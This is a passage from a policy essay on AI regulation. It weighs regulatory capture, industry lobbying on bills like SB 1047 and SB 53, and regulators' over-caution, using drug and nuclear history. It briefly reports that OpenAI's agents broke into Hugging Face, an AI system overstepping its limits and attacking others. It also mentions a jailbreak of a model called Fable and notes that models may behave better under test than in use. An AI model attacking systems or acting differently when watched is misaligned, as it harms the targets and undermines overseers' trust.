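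The large company is still $10 million worse off unless the rule wins it customers. At the same profit margin, it needs about $67 million of extra sales a year to break even, so taking every customer of one $50 million rival would not be enough. It has to get rid of more than one such rival or stop one from growing into a serious threat. But a company that could become a serious threat at the frontier would need a large budget. An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". An audit costing $10 million is 1 percent of a billion-dollar budget. A licence that an agency can refuse, or a long wait for approval, would more plausibly keep out a well-funded rival than the price of an audit.

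Staff also move between the agency and the industry. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators of AI, points out that the people qualified to regulate AI are often the people qualified to build it, so both sides may come to share blind spots about risk. The paper adds that a captured regulator can be worse than none, because it reassures politicians who might otherwise have acted. In the formula, that false reassurance adds to *s*, the danger the rule itself creates.

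The best-known case in AI is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently mentioned his lobbying for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would exempt Mistral. Another expert expected companies to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. That prospect could tempt an official to write lenient rules, but also complicated ones, since companies would pay more for someone who understands them.

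Finally, sincere campaigners give the rule moral cover, as the Baptists did for the bootleggers. In R Street's account, safety advocates meet repeatedly with legislators who still know almost nothing about the subject and teach them which problems matter. Lobbyists then shape the details of the rules to favour their clients.

Industries other than AI could also capture an AI regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom have experience in politics. A central regulator might protect them from AI companies. This risk is plausible if the regulator has broad powers over how people use AI, but much less plausible if it only tests whether models help to make biological weapons.

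### Altman's request for a licence

Bruce Yandle applied the theory to Altman's 2023 testimony in his article for Reason. He allows that Altman's appeal may well have been altruistic, but he thinks it also showed Altman to be a potential bootlegger. A company that helps to set the standards can choose ones it already meets. Other large companies soon made similar appeals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared a licence for AI to a driving licence that a reckless driver can lose, and Google asked for regulation across agencies and countries.

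Yandle draws a parallel with Elizabeth I, who assigned printing rights to members of a guild so that she could control what people printed. This also protected the printers from competition. He has a similar worry about "sandboxes", in which companies try out new AI products with regulators and advisers. The companies would learn what their competitors were developing while officials looked on, and companies that know each other's plans find it easier to avoid competing.

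The theory is at its strongest here, since a licence controls entry directly. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill much milder than licensing, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous. Altman may have supported licensing when it was popular and a distant prospect, then turned against rules when they became likely to pass. That seems at least as likely as what a believer in protective capture could say, which is that OpenAI wanted licences while it had a long lead and lost interest when the lead shrank. A company that is losing its lead has more reason to want protection from rivals.

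According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials told him that AI would be a matter of two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he shouldn't fund AI startups. This is his paraphrase of private meetings, and his firm invests in startups and has campaigned against AI regulation. If his account is accurate, officials had a motive for closing the market that has little to do with lobbying, because a government that wants to control a technology may prefer to deal with a few companies.

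### The charge against pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* drew the same accusation in September 2026. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which quotes him, adds that Amodei asked for audits but did not mention product liability. An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb, whereas liability grows with the harm a product causes. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing for Blaze Media (2026), makes the same charge while accepting that AI poses real risks. He says that large firms can absorb compliance costs and shape common standards more easily than newcomers can.

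The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the longest version of the argument that AI rules would protect the firms they bind. It argues that the leading developers spend enormous sums on training because none can risk falling behind, and several are losing money. An agreement to slow down would let them all spend less at once. The article compares this with the Depression-era plan of Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for government-backed trade associations that would keep prices up. Swope meant his plan to apply only to companies with at least 50 employees, so a plan that spares small firms can still be meant to protect large ones.

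The companies would probably gain from an agreement, but any solution to a prisoner's dilemma benefits the participants, so their gain doesn't show whether the agreement is a cartel or a safety pact. In the earlier example of two companies in a race, an enforceable pact to be careful raises both companies' profits and removes the danger for everyone else. The effect on outsiders depends on what the companies agree to restrict. If they discuss only safety tests and the speed at which models become more capable, customers lose some progress but still benefit from competition on price. If they discuss prices or which customers each will serve, it is an ordinary cartel. An antitrust waiver would have to be narrow to keep talks about safety from leading to talks about prices or customers, and Amodei did ask for a narrow one.

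Critics also complain about who would do the checking. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside the companies, and he named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The American Conservative reports that METR, by its own account, takes no money from AI companies, but that it gets some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposed legislative framework, would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. An evaluator who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be agreeable, whatever his opinions about AI. But this is an objection to letting developers choose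 their inspectors, and a government could assign them instead.

At the end of November Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues that the size of the risk depends on choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. His five principles for legislation drew the same reply, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) called them rules that would rely on institutions tied to Anthropic. One principle is a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

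It is hard to see how the wait would protect the leading firm, because it would give rivals time to catch up. Townhall says that Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A 60-day wait is half of that gap, and a 90-day wait is three quarters of it. While the leader waited, a follower that had not advanced the frontier could keep using its own best model for research and close some of the gap. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four new models in the same autumn. A rule that made every newcomer get approval before training would be different, because it would delay the followers too. Amodei's other principles come closer to that. In Hot Air's summary, companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government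 could block either.

If protective capture does happen, it would most likely hurt open models. A company that has given its model away cannot recall it or monitor its users, so a rule requiring either would amount to a ban on open models. The American Conservative points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work. Rules that squeezed out open models would therefore weaken defenders too. But the same lack of safeguards helps attackers, and the incident doesn't show which effect is larger.

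Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, suggests asking who could afford to comply with a rule instead of what its supporters want. This is a better test, and it makes the record of actual bills more useful than arguments about Amodei's sincerity.

### What the studies counted

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with academics, think-tank staff, congressional staffers and other experts on AI policy. They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a good rule that companies lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that nobody in the industry asked for.

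The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry influence on academic research in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details about models, in 9. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one was the economist who thought barriers to entry irrelevant. Another said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory moats because they had not yet made money from their products.

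That reason is weaker now that the leading developers have large revenues to defend. The study also used a small, non-random sample that excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI, and the interviews took place before any of the laws in question were in force. It is evidence that informed outsiders in early 2024 worried much more about corrosive capture than about protective capture, but it doesn't show which kind was happening. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured at all.

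Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, such as lobbying, officials who take industry jobs, and public campaigns against rules, and marked every one they found in 100 articles. Members of the team had collected 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team counted 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of articles, followed closely by complaints about red tape.

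The counts depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that team members had collected (about 10 articles) but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters (about 2). Two people marked each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which is normal, but their initial disagreement suggests that "capture" was hard to recognise consistently.

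The list also stretches the meaning of "capture" by including ignoring existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair treatment. A company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily captured anyone. And almost nothing on the list covers a company that asks for strict rules in order to burden its rivals, so the study could hardly have found much protective capture even if it were common. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They offer a catalogue of methods, and evidence that resistance to regulation is a routine part of the news about AI.

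Wei and colleagues also noticed that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser, citing statements by Andreessen and his firm among their examples. An investor who says that big companies are behind a safety rule may be right, but he also saves money if the rule fails.

### Which companies fought which bills

If AI rules mainly protect large developers, large developers should want them. The first serious test was California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans and a means of shutting down models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said it should probably pass, and Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

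| Measure | Result | Companies that wanted more regulation | Companies that wanted less |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | xAI's owner; Anthropic, cautiously | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI rules | Senate removed it 99 to 1, 2025 | Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta |
| California's SB 53 | Law, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology trade associations |
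| New York's RAISE Act | Law, 2025 | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, through a campaign fund |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties | In force, 2026 | None prominent | Mistral, Airbus, ASML and others |

This record is evidence against the simple version of protective capture, because the largest companies mostly favored less regulation. Anthropic was the exception among the big developers. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, a transparency law, as well as the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. But Anthropic was smaller than its main competitors in 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't fit the picture of a dominant company using regulation to keep out rivals.

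Anthropic could still have profited from SB 53. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to match them. Anthropic already published a safety policy and test results, which is much of what SB 53 requires, so the law cost it little and cost a less careful rival more. But the same would be true if Anthropic were simply a careful company that wanted others to be careful.

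The bills' sponsors tried to address the worry about small firms by exempting them. SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In the earlier example, a rule with that threshold would cost the company with $50 million in revenue nothing. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the line, for which $10 million is 2 percent of revenue, forty times the share that the $20 billion company pays. That might discourage a company from growing past $500 million, but few would give up a fast-growing business to save 2 percent of revenue.

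Thresholds don't fully protect small companies. A future legislature can lower them, and a threshold set in computing power, like the one in Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing, catches smaller companies as chips get cheaper. Rules may also hurt small companies indirectly. Many of them build on open models that Meta and others give away, and they lose that supply if a rule makes releasing such models risky, even if it exempts the companies themselves. This explains why investors in startups fought SB 1047 even though it exempted nearly all startups. The threshold was supposed to prevent protective capture, but it became a reason to reject the bill when the governor complained in his veto that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

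The evidence for corrosive capture is better. Birhane and colleagues describe a campaign fund, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman also backed a fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. They add that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

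The federal campaign against state laws is harder to classify. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Birhane and colleagues overstate the order by calling it a ban, since a president can't repeal a state's law and the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding instead. Removing state laws without a federal rule to replace them would be corrosive if the state laws were good. But regulation sceptics have a respectable argument for a single national standard, because complying with fifty different laws is a fixed cost that weighs on small firms. A national rule as strict as California's would meet that concern without weakening regulation. The companies that asked for pre-emption before any such rule existed were asking to be freed from state laws with no equivalent in place.

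In Europe, more than 40 companies asked in 2025 for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026), the EU has moved the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Birhane and colleagues argue that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's views in seeking to simplify the law. The sequence fits that reading, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late, so the EU might have delayed the duties even without lobbying.

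OpenAI has since changed sides, at least in public. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. The article compares this with the Chicago meatpackers of 1906, who had supported federal inspection for 15 years because it reopened European markets to them. They disagreed with Congress mostly over who would pay the inspectors. They got the Treasury to pay, and their smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements too.

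R Street's simpler explanation is that companies join in when they expect harsher rules if they stay out. The timing supports this. OpenAI made its appeal weeks after it found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Amodei's five principles appeared shortly before the Democrats, who had promised AI legislation, were due to take over both houses of Congress. Backing a moderate rule to head off a severe one is closer to corrosive capture, even though it looks like support for regulation.

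The same question arises for private checks on developers. In California, SB 813 proposed having private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A developer's support for such a bill would be weak evidence of whether it would protect developers, because much depends on who picks and pays the verifier. Auditors can be captured too. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors already attend and speak at the same events as the companies they might one day have to fail.

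### What would count against the theory

The theory now has an explanation for every result, so someone who reasons this way could never learn from the record that he was wrong. If large companies support a rule and it passes, they wanted protection from competitors. If they support a mild rule, they were heading off a strict one. If they oppose a rule and it fails, they blocked it. If they oppose a rule and it passes anyway, some other interest got its way, or the companies will capture the agency later.

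Wei and colleagues' definition has a related problem. It requires an outcome against the public interest, and their experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation when asked what the public interest was. A safety advocate who thinks lobbying blocked a good bill will call the veto of SB 1047 capture, while a regulation sceptic who thinks the bill was bad will not, even if they agree on every fact about who lobbied whom.

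The remedy is to say in advance which form of capture one expects and what would show it. If capture is protective, the largest developers will spend money to pass a rule, small developers will be its main opponents, and fewer new companies will reach the frontier afterwards. The first prediction has mostly failed so far. The last can be checked against R Street's description of the market before the rules, when leadership had passed back and forth between five or six companies, about ten more were close behind, and quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

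If corrosive capture is at work, the companies a rule would bind will lobby against it, its strictest parts will be dropped from later drafts, and officials will rarely enforce what is left. California's record fits the first two predictions. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 and drops the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. But SB 53 followed a report by experts the governor had convened, so legislators may have changed their minds for good reasons. Enforcement would be better evidence. If California fined a leading developer for breaking SB 53, over the company's objections and by enough to matter to it, the law would have escaped this kind of capture at least once. Stigler wrote only that regulation is acquired by the industry "as a rule", so one fine would not refute him, but several would start to.

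The effect on competition will also be hard to measure. Training costs are rising so fast that the number of frontier developers may well shrink with or without regulation. Companies near the $500 million revenue threshold would provide better evidence. If many of them kept their revenue just below it, or sold themselves to larger companies as they approached it, the rule would be protecting the firms above it. If they kept growing past it, compliance costs would be a poor explanation for a decline in the number of developers.

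## Regulators' knowledge and their incentive to be over-cautious

Regulation sceptics give two reasons to expect that an AI regulator could do a bad job even if no industry had captured it. Officials may not know enough about AI to write sensible rules, and the public blames them for visible harm but not for benefits that arrive late. Ignorance can make rules too strict or too lax, and it mainly lowers *e*, the fraction of the danger that the regulator removes. Lopsided blame leads officials to refuse too often, which raises *C*, the value of the benefits that people forgo.

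### What officials can know

The economist John Cochrane argues that regulators often lack the information and foresight they would need, and that competition would deal better with any problems AI causes, according to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*. Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) endorses the advice of Mani Basharzad, a researcher at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, that "we should do nothing about AI". The article also quotes Cochrane's quip that AI is everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics".

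Waiting for data makes much less sense for a catastrophe than for employment. A government can respond to changes in employment as the figures come in, but the first clear data point on a catastrophe may be the catastrophe itself. A sceptic of regulation who accepts the danger needs to argue instead that officials who act early will focus on the wrong thing.

Computing thresholds are the usual example. Legislators who want a rule to cover only the most capable models cannot measure a model's abilities before it exists, so they have often used the number of calculations in its training instead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that critics have called such definitions both too broad and too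 narrow.

Both complaints can be right. If legislators guess too low, the rule covers harmless models from the start, and even if they guess correctly, it begins to miss dangerous ones as soon as engineers become more efficient. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, where dangerous abilities appear in the year it passes, and the computing power needed for any given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer can reach the same abilities with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold.

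Developers and their customers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on selected examples) or giving it scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Carpenter and Ezell note that this makes it hard to say when a model has become a new product. Thresholds based on a company's size avoid part of this difficulty because they don't depend on any single model.

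American officials ran into the knowledge problem in June 2026. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Anthropic had to temporarily withdraw its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds. The administration said that one of them, Fable, could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *AI #173*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, called this impossible because a model that is good at writing secure code also has the skills to attack insecure code. It argued that Anthropic could stop blocking requests that use those skills or remove much of Fable's ability to program, but that neither would be a fix. The government lifted its restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

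Sceptics can fairly count this as a case of officials demanding something that doesn't exist. But the White House was improvising with trade law, and no AI regulator was involved. Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude instead that Congress should set up an expert agency with proper rules. The episode is much stronger evidence about officials without technical staff than about those who have them.

Demsetz's advice to compare real regulators with real markets applies to knowledge too. Sometimes a company knows something that officials don't, such as how a model behaved in internal tests, so its decision is better informed than theirs would be, though a disclosure rule can narrow the gap. At other times nobody knows, as when OpenAI released Astra. The company then knows no more than a regulator would and differs only in its stake in the outcome.

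### The arithmetic of blame

The claim about blame is easier to state exactly. Suppose an agency has to decide whether to let a product on to the market. If the product is harmless, people gain a benefit *G* from having it. If it is harmful, they lose *H*. Let *x* be the chance that it is harmful. Approval is worthwhile on average if

(1 − *x*) × *G* > *x* × *H*,

which is the same as saying that *x* is below *G*/(*G* + *H*). That fraction is society's bar.

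Officials are blamed heavily for approving something harmful and only lightly for holding back something good, and they don't bear *H* or receive *G* themselves. If they weigh these two kinds of blame instead of harm and benefit, and the first is nine times as heavy as the second, they will approve a product only when *x* is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Society's threshold is 50 percent when *G* and *H* are equal, so the agency will refuse a product with a 30 percent chance of being harmful, even though it should go on sale.

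The argument depends on the size of the harm, however.

| Harm compared with benefit | Society's bar | Officials' bar, with blame at nine to one | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10% | Refuse products with a risk between 10% and 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 10% | None |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 10% | Approve products with a risk between 1% and 10% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% | 10% | Approve products with a risk between 0.1% and 10% |

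Officials are too cautious only if the ratio of blame for a bad approval to blame for a bad refusal is larger than the ratio of harm to benefit. Officials who feel nine times as much blame for a bad approval as for a bad refusal are not cautious enough when the harm is 99 times the benefit.

Blame grows with the damage up to a point, so the nine-to-one ratio is unlikely to hold for every product. An official who approved a drug that killed 10,000 people would suffer more than one whose mistake killed ten. But officials can lose their careers only once, and after an extinction nobody would be left to blame them. They therefore have something like a judgment-proof problem of their own. A sceptic who accepts existential risk can't assume that regulators will be too strict about it.

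In practice an agency usually asks for more tests instead of refusing a product permanently. *G* is then only what people lose while they wait, and *H* is only the harm that the tests would prevent. Suppose a new model would be worth $40 billion a year more than the one it replaces, the tests take three months, and they would prevent $990 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. Waiting costs $10 billion, so society's bar is 10/(10 + 990), or 1 percent, and the tests are worth the delay if the chance of danger is higher than that.

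That assumes the tests would catch every dangerous model. If they would catch only one in ten, waiting prevents a tenth of the damage, or $99 billion, and the bar rises to about 9 percent. An agency that doesn't know how to test therefore has much less reason to make anyone wait, so its ignorance makes excessive caution worse.

### Drugs, reactors and ethics boards

Jason Crawford has collected historical examples of this asymmetry. In *Who regulates the regulators?*, published by Roots of Progress, he writes that regulators are blamed for anything that goes wrong but not for slowing progress, and get no credit for approving things that turn out well. He adds that rules tighten after each disaster and seldom loosen, because loosening them looks like indifference to safety.

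His most direct evidence is an anecdote from a former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In the early 1980s, when the average review took more than two and a half years, the official's team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin four months after the application. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is one story from a critic of the agency, but the supervisor's reasoning is what one would expect from the formula.

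The history of drug law shows the ratchet more clearly. Congress first gave the FDA's predecessor power over drugs in 1906, mainly to punish false labels after the fact. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and over 100 people died. Congress responded a year later by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically.

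The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 infants in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but in 1962 Congress still passed a much stricter one, which required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, lengthened the review to 180 days, and abolished automatic approval. The effectiveness requirement had nothing to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had proposed it earlier, after an investigation of drug prices, and the thalidomide scare led Congress to pass his bill.

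In a well-known 1973 study, Sam Peltzman, the economist who defends the milder version of Stigler's theory, used the pattern of earlier years to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. He concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably reducing the share of ineffective drugs among those that reached the market. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

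Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. The number of new drugs had started to drop before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but considerably more in the United States. This suggests that the 1962 law caused a significant part of the fall, though less than a before-and-after count implies.

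Crawford has little complaint about the 1938 law. The next fifteen years or so were a golden age for antibiotics, and American death rates fell faster than at any other time in the century. His history is therefore more a case against heavy approval requirements than against approval itself. Automatic approval also looks like a sensible remedy for lopsided blame, because an official who does nothing no longer delays anything. For AI, though, it would mean that an understaffed agency let dangerous models through by default.

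Nuclear power is Crawford's clearest example of over-cautious regulation. In the 1960s the industry was growing fast enough to eventually supply about as much electricity as the whole world uses today, but it levelled off at roughly a tenth of that. He mainly blames a rapid tightening of rules around 1970, though he grants that the causes are controversial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later adopted the principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Regulators considered a precaution reasonable as long as nuclear power cost about as much as other electricity. If a company found a cheaper way to build plants, regulators could require further precautions that used up the saving, so nuclear power could never become cheaper than other sources.

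But other countries and the US Navy use the same principle, and some of them apply it without making reactors unaffordable. Officials everywhere face blame for radiation accidents, so blame alone can't explain the American result. The Navy's experience suggests that it also matters whom regulators work for. The Navy needs its reactors, so the people who set its limits work for an organisation that suffers if they are too strict, which brings *G* back into their decision.

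The ethics boards that review medical research appeared around 1974, after researchers had injected patients with cancer cells and infected disabled children with hepatitis. According to Simon Whitney's book, which Crawford draws on, the boards worked well for almost 25 years. Then, from about 1998, federal officials under pressure from Congress shut down research at about a dozen leading centres, often over trivial violations. In 2001 they also suspended research at Johns Hopkins University, after a volunteer died in an asthma study. The institutions hired professional administrators whose main job was to prevent any future violation. One board later wanted people having a heart attack to read a four-page consent form.

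The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book, estimated that the boards save a handful of people a year and cause 10,000 to 100,000 deaths by slowing research. The tenfold range makes this little more than an informed guess. The timing of the change in the boards is better evidence. They had been reasonable for decades, though the public could have blamed them just as easily then. They changed because of a punishment so severe that the institutions built a bureaucracy to avoid another.

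Crawford thinks over-caution also occurs outside government. He cites a former Google employee's account that a minor change to a minor product needed more than 15 approvals. In his view, competitors can eventually punish an over-cautious company, but nobody can take customers away from a national regulator. He also wonders whether building codes, restaurant inspections and driving licences have escaped the pattern. He chose his examples because they went wrong, so they don't show how often regulators become over-cautious.

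### An FDA for AI

The drug comparison became a live issue when Kevin Hassett, Trump's senior economic adviser, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", as with drugs. Neil Chilson replied in his newsletter, Out of Control, with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. It points out that the FDA approved the first beta blocker, a heart drug, three years after Europe and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. Experts have estimated that such delays kill thousands of people a year. Chilson calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard", and nobody blames the agency for them.

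He thinks the same delay would do more damage in AI, because a model is a general tool. Delaying one slows diagnosis, drug discovery, fraud detection and much else at once, whereas delaying a heart drug harms heart patients. He also writes that models are out of date in 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. He argues that requiring approval for a system that produces speech looks like prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. He wants the government to support voluntary testing, technical standards, and early access to strong models for people who defend computer networks.

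The figure of 10 to 15 years is the weakest part of Chilson's argument. It covers everything from discovery to registration, including laboratory work that a company would do under any law, so it is longer than the FDA's review. The short life of a model strengthens his case, though, because a model that is useful for a year would lose a quarter of its value to a three-month review. However, he counts the people who died waiting for beta blockers and leaves out the American children whom the same caution spared from thalidomide.

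Blame may also be less lopsided in AI than in medicine. Patients who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them, but Fable's customers noticed at once when it disappeared. Developers are rich and vocal, and politicians worry about falling behind China. After Hassett's remark, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised that Trump would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Even in medicine, regulators can be blamed for delay when its victims are organised. Chilson himself describes how more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS treatments.

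Carpenter and Ezell ask, more usefully, what an approval agency needs in order to work at all. They list the conditions that make approval regulation possible for drugs and consider how far frontier AI meets them.

| What approval needs | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | One molecule | Developers and customers keep altering the model |
| Harms that people know how to look for | Liver and heart damage, with established measures | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined |
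| Testing that outsiders can observe | Registered trials in hospitals and clinics | Developers control the models and the results |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors mostly ignore unlicensed drugs | Large training runs are visible to data centres, but small modifications are not |
| Few enough companies to watch | A large but manageable number | A handful now, perhaps many more later |

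Unknown harms seem the hardest of these to deal with. Regulators ran stress tests on banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but they hadn't imagined a fall in house prices severe enough to matter. Tests of AI models are also biased towards dangers that people have already thought of, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. A failed drug does no harm if it isn't sold, but thieves can steal and run an unreleased model. An agency might therefore have to approve the training of a model as well as its release, which would give it much more power than the FDA has.

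Even an established agency struggles to make companies keep their promises. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies on them. Bank supervision works better, but American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners to do it. No government watches AI developers nearly as closely.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud providers could probably detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. They also describe an advantage of approval that Chilson leaves out. Drug companies earn most of their profit from new products, so they behave well toward an agency whose permission they will need again. Frontier developers release a new model every few months, so they have even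 more reason to keep a regulator's trust.

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of this work, Carpenter (2024) allows that the libertarian critics of an FDA for AI "may have it right". But he suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than most, so governments could try parts of the approval model and learn from the results. This is the opposite of Crawford's ratchet. Recent events mostly favour Carpenter. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect, and the restrictions on Fable lasted only weeks. Still, the ratchet Crawford describes took decades to tighten, and these rules were all new. None had yet acquired a permanent staff or an industry that depended on it.

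### What current proposals would cost

Almost none of the safety laws that American states have passed resemble drug approval, and their supporters say they are cheap. Claudia Wilson argues in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) that mandatory testing costs too little compared with training to slow innovation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates the costs of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by Dean Ball. All three require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find.

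Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test models, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's next big model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would be at most 0.1 percent of that. People at AI companies told him that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying by ten, which gives 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for what safety advocates would ask for next, mainly outside audits and chips that report their location. If America has ten times China's computing power, a 2 percent added cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

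The percentage depends heavily on the cost of training. For a developer whose biggest run costs $1 billion, the same $25 million is 2.5 percent, and the tenfold markup would raise it to 25 percent. The markup probably wouldn't be exactly tenfold for a smaller developer, but the estimate fits the few richest companies better than the rest.

Rohit Krishnan objects to the method in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in his newsletter Strange Loop Canon. He argues that a company can't keep safety work separate, because everyone else has to coordinate with it, and that slows the whole organisation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by much more than that. He grants that Facebook presumably finds the lawyers worth it. He also expects small rules to grow, as they did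 in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

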